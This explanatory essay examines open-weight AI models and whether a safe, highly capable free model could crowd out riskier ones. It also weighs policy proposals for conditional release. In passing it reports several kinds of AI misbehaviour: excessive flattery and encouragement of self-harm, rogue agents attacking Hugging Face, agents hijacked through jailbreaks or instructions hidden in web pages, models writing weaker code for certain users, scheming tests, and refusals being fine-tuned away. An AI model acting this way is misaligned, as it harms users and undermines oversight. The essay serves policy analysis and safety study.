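# Making the safest AI models also the most capable freely available ones

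## Open-weight models and the idea of a safe default

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The debate about such models mostly concerns large language models, which produce text and computer code and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own. Some companies, many of them Chinese, publish these models for free and then have little control over who uses them or for what.

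Some people who worry about dangerous AI propose releasing a free model as a "safe default". It would be well aligned (it does what its users legitimately want and declines to help with serious harm) and so capable, cheap and convenient that most people would choose it over other free models without thinking about safety. Others object that people can train the good behaviour out of a released model, and conclude that developers should release only models whose safeguards last. Another worry is that the few people who want to cause mass harm will avoid the default however good it is. To judge between these views, it helps to know how developers make a model and what they hand over when they release one.

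### What a developer releases

The parameters, or weights, of a model are the numbers that training produces. A model the size of Meta's Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of them, stored in a file that can take up several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The computer picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of this requires the developer's permission or an internet connection.

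The weights start out random, and pretraining gives them most of their value. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average of −log p_θ(next token | preceding text), which is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. In becoming good at this, the model learns a great deal of chemistry, law and programming, including the dangerous parts. Additional training then steers it towards answers that people rate highly (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*). This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave acceptably in other ways.

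Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A popular shortcut called LoRA trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. According to AI Central, this takes hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

The order of these stages matters a lot for safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that researchers have found it hard to remove that knowledge afterwards. So a model that declines to answer a dangerous question may well still contain the answer.

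"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though many writers, including Seger and colleagues, use "open source" loosely for both. A fully open-source project such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data, training code and evaluation methods along with the weights, so that outsiders can check what went into the model and try to reproduce it. Most well-known free models come without the data, code or evaluation methods. The weights of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, stay on the company's servers, and customers send requests through an app or an API, a connection that lets one program call another.

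### Downloading, modifying and training

People who speak of "access to AI" can mean three rather different freedoms.

The freedom to download a model is the most common and, in theory, the least demanding, but most people's equipment cannot handle the largest files. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. They take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. No ordinary home computer can run the model, so anyone who wants to use it has to rent hardware or go through a hosting company, which could in principle watch for misuse. People can run smaller models themselves, without even that check. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, runs on a computer with one graphics card.

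Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model, compress it or combine it with another, and pass on the result, which is called a derivative. Licences usually allow this. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model on two conditions, both commercial and unrelated to safety. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, companies that sell access to the model and take in over $20 million a year need a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name.

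The freedom to train a model from scratch still belongs to well-funded organisations, because pretraining takes so much computing power. Better algorithms erode that barrier. If the computation needed to reach some fixed level of capability halves every h months, then a model that needs C₀ operations today will need C₀ · 2^(−t/h) after t months. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, give a rough idea of h. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126 on the institute's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model of December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth as many, and scores 146. A fivefold fall in 33 months gives an h of about 14 months. The real figure for GPT-4's level should be shorter, since DeepSeek's model is much the better of the two.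 (Both compute figures are estimates, and better training data or the outputs of stronger models may account for part of the gain.)

If this trend continued, an individual could eventually train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.2. Suppose that one data-centre chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Training DeepSeek-V3.2 would then take roughly 330 chip-years, or a thousand chips working for four months. If the compute required halved every year, eight chips, which fit in one server, could do the same job in the same time seven years later. The trend might not hold that long, and cheaper chips could bring the date forward. A model of 2025 quality would be far behind the best models of the early 2030s, but some capabilities are dangerous in absolute terms. A person who trains a model from scratch also has no safeguards to remove, and rules about who may publish weights would not apply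 to them.

### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released a few months later and that had over three million monthly downloads when they wrote. If it had had a similar flaw, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy and published a corrected one, but all the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

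Corrections face the same difficulty. Seger and colleagues observe that a developer cannot make users install a patch, and that people who exploit a flaw have every reason to keep the old version. The operator of a closed model can also check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns in their requests and ban them. The developer of an open-weight model loses these controls because the requests never leave the user's machine.

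Closed developers also rely heavily on filters, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which may be useful to an honest business, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filter off. Any protection meant to stay with the model therefore has to be in the weights, where fine-tuning can alter it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the developer's options for detecting misuse, improving safeguards and withdrawing the model as "lost permanently" on release.

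This permanence is also a large part of why people want open weights. AISI notes that organisations can keep their data in house, adapt the model to their own work and build on something that no provider can change or discontinue, and that researchers can study the weights directly. AI Central noted that when Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, every application built on them had to switch models or stop working. The lack of outside control sometimes helps defenders too. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used a Chinese open-weight model to fight off an attack by rogue OpenAI agents in July 2026 because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

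### The open frontier in late 2026

The open frontier is the highest capability available in any open-weight model at a given time, and Chinese companies have set it for most of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 led in the summer, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and several DeepSeek models close behind. Alibaba's Qwen family also belongs in this group, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found it far ahead in downloads at the start of the year. Kimi K3.1 Pro then overtook them all, as Franzen (2026) had predicted in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* before its weights were released. IT之家 reported that it came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models using over 17,500 real working sessions.

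American companies are releasing open-weight models again, though mostly not their best ones. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, and its AI chief Alexandr Wang called it "the most capable US open-weight model to date", as quoted in Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). That same week Meta announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection also released open models for businesses in October, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes. OpenAI and Google have published open-weight models (gpt-oss and Gemma) while keeping their flagships closed. The French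 company Mistral has released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters.

Researchers usually express the distance to the closed models in months: they take an open-weight model's score and ask how much earlier a closed model had reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026 with 151.6 points on Epoch AI's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored above that on its release five months before. Three days after K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which stands almost eight points higher. The uncertainty is considerable, with a plausible range of 148 to 159 for K2.6 and 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so single comparisons deserve less trust than averages. The averages and other recent measurements, several of them from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its work on the subject, look like this:

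| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

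AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3) did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up on its tests. But it warned that this trend did not predict whether they would match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" on cyber tasks, but ranked it as probably the best open-weight model at the time. Epoch AI's longer lag in October could reflect the April jump or a different set of tests.

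General indices may overstate how capable open models are. In late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of the weight rests on private questions or hidden answers, which developers can't train for. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public, had 46. No model with published weights scored above 32, so the top score for an open-weight model rose by 14 points when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights a week later. K3.1 Pro looks closer by another measure. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 93 days behind one closed American model, though still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on the Intelligence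 Index.

Open models probably trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, with the upper end more plausible for cyber work. A developer that wants a safe model to become the default has to beat the best open models, not the best closed ones, and keep doing so as competitors release something better every month or two. The leading American companies already have models good enough to do this, but so far they have mostly chosen to keep them closed. Price also matters. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

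Governments are not taking over the control that developers give up when they release a model's weights. The Trump administration told AI companies in August 2026 that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Even a stricter government could do little about copies that people already have. If nobody can control which models others run, the question is whether the quality of the free option can influence what most of them choose.

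## The case for making safe open models the ones people choose

The idea of getting a safe system to everyone first predates its application to free models. Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in *Nearcast-based “deployment problem” analysis* what a careful AI company should do when it is close to building a very powerful system and less careful companies are not far behind. If it holds back, someone else will probably go ahead. Karnofsky concluded that the company should make its system safe and then deploy it widely, so that safe systems stay ahead of dangerous ones.

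### A careful company and its rivals

In his scenario, an imaginary company called Magma expects to develop transformative AI within a year, meaning roughly AI that can automate the work people do to advance science and technology. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. If it rushes, its system may have goals of its own and the ability to pursue them against human wishes, but if it waits too long, a rival may deploy a system with the same flaw.

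Suppose Magma builds a system that is both very powerful and reliably aligned. Other companies could still deploy dangerous systems, so Magma tries to start a feedback loop by deploying its own before more dangerous actors have anything as advanced. Because people regard Magma's system as safe, it gets "wide rollouts and a lot of resources". Magma and other careful developers then use it to help research the next generation, which keeps them ahead.

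Safe systems in wide use could also make dangerous ones less harmful. If many organisations use AI to find and patch security holes, an attacker with an equally capable AI will find fewer of them. Karnofsky (2022) adds in *Racing through a minefield* that a misaligned system would have more trouble making money or gaining allies if it had to compete with safe systems of similar ability.

He was far from sure that this would work. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, he would find the situation nerve-wracking, because many companies and governments might try to build their own and some would skip the extra 10%. The best safe systems might also be unable to contain the harm that others cause, and in that case he thought governments should clamp down on AI development. He said less about people misusing an aligned system, but he noted in a footnote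 that developers might find it fairly easy to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and that others might find it just as easy to train the refusals out.

Magma can mostly avoid that last problem because it keeps its weights secret, and Karnofsky lists protecting them from theft among its priorities. People who apply his argument to open-weight models keep the goal of getting safe systems to everyone first but give up guarding the weights. Releasing the weights also weakens the feedback loop. A closed developer can spend what it earns from users on its next model. When the weights are free, any hosting company can sell access to the model and the developer may receive little of that money, so someone else has to pay for the next safe release.

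### Who would pay for it

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks the American government should try to make safe open models the ones people choose. He accepts that open weights carry special risks but thinks an American ban would be a big mistake, because Chinese companies would keep releasing models and would have the open-model market to themselves. Closed American models couldn't take it from them, because many users want the low price and control that only open weights offer. A safer open model could draw these users away from dangerous ones, an effect known as crowding out.

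Hedlin believes the United States is best placed to do this. It has a large pool of researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, and by one count it developed 59 significant models last year to China's 35. He wants it to develop guardrails that people can't easily remove and better ways of removing dangerous capabilities from open models, and to share both with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. His safety case therefore depends a good deal on research that has yet to succeed. If that research fails, his programme would produce more capable American open models with guardrails as easy to remove as those on other open models.

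Hedlin's main proposal is an advance market commitment. The government would publish objective criteria for performance and safety and promise a fixed sum to American labs whose open-weight models meet them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the labs. The promise would help labs raise money before the government paid anything, because investors are wary of a product that the developer gives away, and a lab could point them to a guaranteed buyer. He thinks the sum has to be in the tens of billions of dollars.

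The safety criteria would matter more than the amount paid. If a model could qualify by refusing harmful requests on the day of its release, the government might pay for a very capable model that anyone could make dangerous with a little fine-tuning. If evaluators also tested each model after trying to fine-tune its safeguards away, labs would have a reason to build safeguards that are hard to remove.

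He adds two smaller measures. Government agencies that benefit most from customising and hosting their own models would prefer secure American open-weight models to closed ones. The leading closed labs would also consider selling distillation rights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and a lab that bought the rights could approach the ability of the best closed models faster. This might suit companies that have excellent models but don't want to publish them. However, the open lab would choose which outputs to train on, and it could easily copy the closed model's ability without much of its caution.

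*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes rewarding labs for open releases with a legal privilege instead of public money. The leading labs want Congress to grant them an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without breaking competition law. Under the proposal, labs would get it if they committed to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The institute attributes the success of Chinese models partly to the lack of such a schedule in America. American open releases are voluntary one-offs, so a business that builds on one can't count on a successor.

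The trade has something in common with Magma's situation, since Karnofsky wanted careful companies to make deals that would reduce the pressure to race, and competition law can get in the way of such deals. Its weakness is that a release must be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, without giving away too much of the lab's intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute argues that such models exist but concedes that the range is narrow. It will probably get narrower, because the best Chinese open model improves every few months, which raises the minimum capability an American release has to offer, while the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to publish stays roughly where it is. The minimum could eventually pass that level, unless evaluators judge each release by the danger it adds beyond the models people already have.

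### Safety, commerce and China

Both proposals combine safety arguments with arguments about competition between the United States and China. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether an argument would still hold if the safest open model came from China.

In tests cited by the Manhattan Institute, CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The American reference models complied with 8%. Attackers were also about 12 times as likely to hijack an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) if it ran on DeepSeek than if it ran on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. These differences matter to users whatever the developer's nationality. Open weights alone don't explain them, because OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least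 as well as every DeepSeek model.

The institute also objects that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese government narratives and that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence. It worries about hidden backdoors, though it acknowledges there is no public evidence of a state-planted one in a Chinese model. These are reasonable concerns for an American agency, but an American model with no safeguards would address most of them without helping to make safe models the default.

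A study by the consultancy Booz Allen, which the institute also cites, is harder to classify. Three of the four Chinese coding models tested wrote more vulnerable code when the testers said the user worked for the US government. The vulnerabilities are a safety problem for anyone who runs the code, and they are also a matter of national security because the models wrote more of them for US government users.

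Hedlin also argues that the United States and China would find it easier to agree on common safety standards if both published powerful open-weight models, because each would be accepting comparable limits. If only China had such models, an American proposal to regulate them might look like a pretext for holding back Chinese industry. He may be right, but this helps only if the two governments reach an agreement, and until then, acting on his argument would mean both countries releasing stronger models.

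A safe open model can crowd out less safe ones no matter who releases it. A well-aligned model from Moonshot would do this as well as one from Meta, and better if more people used it. This fits with Hedlin's wish to share safety methods with China. The Manhattan Institute, however, also wants to keep China from dominating open-weight AI, so a safe Chinese default would achieve only part of what it wants.

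*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of July 24, makes mostly commercial arguments. Its 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Hugging Face. The letter argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and hospitals build on advanced models without paying top prices for every task, create competition among cloud companies and chip makers as well as model developers, and protect customers from dependence on a single supplier. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft led the effort and that 210 more signatories joined later, including OpenAI. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to head off American restrictions on open models. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software that people buy more of when models are cheap, so their support is weak evidence that open models are safe.

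The letter's signatories admit that developers lose control of the weights they release, but they make three safety arguments in reply: defenders need models as capable as the attackers', a few closed models would be single points of failure, and many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses that one company would miss. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to defend against the July attack is a good example in support of the first argument. The comparison with open-source software is less convincing, because nobody can yet read a model's weights and see what they do, as a programmer can with source code.

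These arguments would support releasing almost any capable model, whether or not it is safer than its rivals, and the signatories don't propose a safety standard that a model must meet before release. The Hugging Face case even counts against the idea of a safe default. If a well-aligned model had refused cybersecurity requests, as the closed ones did, the company's staff would still have gone to GLM-5.2.

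Anthropic did not sign the letter. Willison reports that the company published its own position three days later, saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about cyber and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, a technique the letter's signatories mostly defend.

### What has to be true

The case for a safe default needs five things to be true, or at least mostly true:

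1. A safe model can be the best free one. This requires a small alignment tax, meaning that the safer model gives up little in capability, cost or convenience, and it requires someone to keep paying for new versions.
2. People take the best free model. They might instead stay with what they know or choose by price, hardware or licence. The Manhattan Institute notes that 81% of the larger Chinese releases carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.
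3. Safety does not repel them. Users may leave a model that refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, a fault known as over-refusal.
4. The good behaviour survives modification. Many people will run a derivative, often one that a stranger has fine-tuned or compressed for some unrelated purpose.
5. The release does not help malicious actors more than it draws them away from worse models. A strong free model is also a strong starting point for someone who wants to build a dangerous one.

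The strategy does less good than its supporters hope if people don't choose the safe model, or if the model loses its good behaviour when they adapt it. A more serious problem arises if the release helps malicious actors more than it hinders them, because the strategy could then do net harm even if everyone else behaves as planned.

### The arithmetic of ordinary accidents

The case is easiest to make for harm that nobody intends. An agent deletes the wrong files, follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, or encourages a distressed person to do something dangerous. Let r be the share of deployments that the safe default reaches and c the fraction by which it cuts the average harm in each of them. If the deployments it doesn't reach stay as they are, the harm that remains is

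(1 − r) + r(1 − c) = 1 − rc

as a share of the original total, so the default removes rc. With invented numbers, a default that reaches 95% of deployments and cuts harm by 80% in each removes 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the total.

Of the remaining 24%, 5 points come from people who use something else and 19 from accidents with the default. Getting everyone to use the default would remove only 4 points, because the new users would still have some accidents with it, while a default that never caused accidents would remove 19. To reduce accidents, the developer of a popular default should focus more on improving the model than on the few people who don't use it.

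A real value for c is hard to find, but the hijacking tests give a rough idea of how large it could be. If an agent on DeepSeek is 12 times as likely to be hijacked as one on GPT-5 or Opus 4, switching to a model as resistant as those two would prevent about 92% of hijackings. But GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, and the result for gpt-oss shows only that an open model can do at least as well as DeepSeek. c also depends on what people would otherwise have used, so it gets smaller as the competing open models get safer.

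The result is sensitive to a few other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Accident harm removed |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| The 5% that the default doesn't reach cause 20% of the harm | 64% |
| Free access doubles the number of deployments, with all the new ones on the default | 56% |
| Half of the default's deployments use derivatives that have lost its good behaviour | 38% |

Modification reduces the benefit most here, although it is pessimistic to assume that half of all deployments lose all the good behaviour. The default would have to lead to new deployments numbering 3.8 times the original total before accidents returned to their original level. However, some of its users might come from closed models with monitoring and filters, and switching could make their use less safe.

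Wide adoption of a single model also carries a risk that averages don't show. If 95% of deployments run on one model, a flaw in it affects nearly all of them at once, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. The industry letter's signatories worry about single points of failure in closed AI, and a dominant open model would create a similar problem. Two or three good defaults from different developers would probably be safer than one.

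The case for making safe open models the default looks strong where the harm is accidental. Most people who run a free model don't want it to misbehave, so they have little reason to remove its good behaviour, and even partial success prevents a lot of harm. Deliberate misuse has to be assessed separately, because the people most likely to avoid the default model may be the ones who would do most of the damage.

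### Open models as research material

Since 2023, some alignment researchers have defended open weights for their value to research, regardless of which models most people choose. They expect alignment to progress mainly through experiments rather than a theoretical breakthrough, and many of those experiments require access to the weights. Researchers can't use an ordinary API to find out how a model represents a lie, or to change its behaviour by altering its internal calculations. If developers had stopped publishing large language models in early 2019, outsiders could have studied BERT, an early Google model, but couldn't have done their later work on GPT-2 and Llama.

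Open models also let more people work on alignment. In 2023 the largest labs' teams for alignment and interpretability (the study of how models work inside) probably had no more than about 50 members each. There were far more academics and hobbyists, and they were more likely to try unusual ideas because they didn't follow the labs' plans. Companies can do much of their work on capabilities with closed models, and have commercial reasons to do it anyway. Restricting open weights would therefore slow alignment research more than it would slow capabilities.

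This argument would hold even if no ordinary user switched to a safer model, because it depends only on researchers having a realistic model to study. A badly aligned model can serve that purpose as well as a well-aligned one, and sometimes better. The argument therefore gives only modest support to making safe models the default. Researchers can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss, so another open model would help them mainly if it contained new safeguards to test.

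The argument also depended on open models staying well behind the leading closed ones. Supporters said they would change their minds if open models began to advance the frontier themselves, or if someone released agents that could escape their users and survive independently on the internet. Open models still trail the closed frontier by three to seven months, but that lag is short enough that the argument deserves less confidence today than it did in 2023.

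## The case for releasing only models whose safeguards last

As that lag shrinks, what people can do with a released model after altering it matters more. Some developers and policy researchers value open weights but would require the developer to show, before each release, that the model would remain acceptably safe even if someone tried to undo its safeguards.

Nobody can take back a release, so the developer has to do this work beforehand. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cites the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a warning. People discovered only after its release that it could generate child sexual abuse material, and copies kept circulating after it was withdrawn.

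### Thinking Machines' two questions

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published two open-weight models in July 2026, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company wants strong open models to exist because it thinks the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, and because a few labs would otherwise hold most of the expertise. But it considers indiscriminate release unsafe, so before publishing weights it asks whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready.

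To answer the question about the model, the company looks at which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can get it, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. The question about the ecosystem concerns everyone who would have to cope with misuse. If they patch their systems or learn to catch attacks in progress, a model too dangerous to publish today could become safe enough later without any change to its weights.

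Defenders prepare by working with capable models, but each new group with access includes people who could misuse them. Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages. Selected defenders would first get API access, as when Anthropic let a small group of trusted organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to prepare their defences. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model, and vetted researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights, so that the developer could see how people try to misuse the model while still having some control over it. At each stage the company would "choose the most open option the evidence supports", which might never be a full release.

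Hosted fine-tuning is the most interesting of these stages. Users train their own version of the model with their own data, but the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the provider can monitor what they do and cut them off. This offers much of the flexibility of open weights, though not the privacy or permanence. (Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage.)

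The company acknowledges that it has yet to work out what evidence should justify moving to the framework's next stage, what should stop a release, and how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready. Without those answers, both cautious and reckless developers could claim to follow the framework.

### How Inkling passed

Neither Inkling nor Inkling-Small was among the most capable models, so Thinking Machines mainly assessed marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. It also considered whether image and audio input, customisation or easy access could make an existing danger easier to exploit. Easy access is a concern with the smaller model, which in compressed form runs on a single data-centre chip, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

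The company's internal tests covered dangerous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, requests for harmful content or actions, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Both models performed about as well as other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release:

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
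| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being in a test |

According to Thinking Machines, the outside testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models.

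Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find out how dangerous its models could become, much as OpenAI had done for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also describes tests on variants with their refusals suppressed. These tests matter most for the conditional view, because their results don't depend on any safeguard holding. The company concluded that Inkling posed no material risk beyond that of existing open models.

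However, Inkling is not an example of a model with lasting safeguards. Even as shipped, it sometimes complied with harmful requests that testers framed as role-play or phrased indirectly. Thinking Machines considers this normal for open-weight models and recommends adding outside filters, though malicious users can leave them off. Inkling passed because, even without its safeguards, it let people do little that they couldn't already do with other open models.

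A developer that wants its model to become the default can't easily pass in the same way. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line computer work, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. A model strong enough to win users over from GLM-5.2 would also be more likely to add dangerous capabilities.

Marginal risk also has a weakness as a standard, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose each new model is 5% more dangerous than the worst existing one, and evaluators consider 5% immaterial. Fourteen releases would then roughly double the danger (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98), although every model passed. With a release every two months, this would take less than two and a half years.

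### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether to release a model's weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area the company asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. It then assigns the model to one of three tiers for that area:

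| Tier | The model's capability in that area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis of how close the risk comes to a red line, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee |
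| L3 | At or above the frontier | The red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin |

For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release and considers releasing the model in stages. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

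DeepSeek's tests without guardrails may be less demanding than they sound. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek turns off the protections that normally run on its servers when it tests each model it plans to open. That is the right starting point, but a model can still refuse harmful requests in such a test, and someone could later train the refusals out. DeepSeek would also have to fine-tune the model, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, to find out what a determined person could do with it.

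Both boundaries between the tiers also move whenever someone releases a stronger model. If a closed lab makes a big advance, a model in L3 can drop to L2 without becoming safer. The reverse could happen if closed labs slow down. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January for safety reasons. Delays like this would give DeepSeek's models time to reach L3. The red-line analysis could correct for these shifts if DeepSeek kept the red line fixed. Besides a model's marginal contribution to risk, the company records how much it adds to the total risk over time, which would reveal a series of small increases like the one above.

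Because DeepSeek assigns tiers by area, a model could in principle be the most capable open model for ordinary work and still be L1 for biology. This is probably the best chance to combine a safe default with conditional release. It depends on whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for example by leaving it out of the training data, without making the model worse at other things. Thinking Machines is researching this but warns that a model with good general reasoning might work out the missing knowledge.

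DeepSeek enforces all of this itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's teams, though it can invite outside experts. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit, and 程 notes that nobody has settled how to measure the safety margin. Outsiders have little reason to trust a documented margin they can't examine.

### Limited releases and waiting periods

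The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants standards that apply to every developer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. They propose tiered release, in which a model becomes more open as the evidence for its safety improves. Government AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and test methods with experts in fields such as chemical weapons.

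Most models would remain freely downloadable under this scheme. If a model exceeded the thresholds but was valuable to science, its developer could give the weights only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could use a sandbox, which would let them run experiments on the model without obtaining its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

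Sharing weights with approved researchers is risky because one leak is enough to make them public. If 200 groups each had an independent 1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Having researchers use the model in a sandbox avoids most of this risk, since they never hold a copy of the weights.

An older proposal would give society time to prepare before a model is released. In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on open source AI*, the alignment researcher Sam Marks starts with how security researchers handle newly discovered flaws. When Google found an attack on SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic function, it announced the problem but gave people 90 days to stop using SHA-1 before publishing the details.

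Marks would have evaluators fine-tune a model, connect it to tools and the best closed models, and look for serious new harms. They would disclose their findings to the government or others who could act on them, and the developer could publish the weights once society had adequate protection. For example, if the model could write phishing messages as well as a human expert, someone would first have to provide a free tool that reliably detects them. Unlike Google, the developer couldn't set a deadline, so the release would have to wait even if a fix took ten years.

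He only about half endorsed his own plan. Evaluators might miss harms that millions of users would later find, and a published model that was safe at first could become dangerous when combined with a newer closed one. Commenters objected that the plan could amount to a ban, since smaller developers couldn't afford the evaluations and nobody else would have much incentive to finish the protections. Some supporters of a disclosure period would therefore set a fixed length for it.

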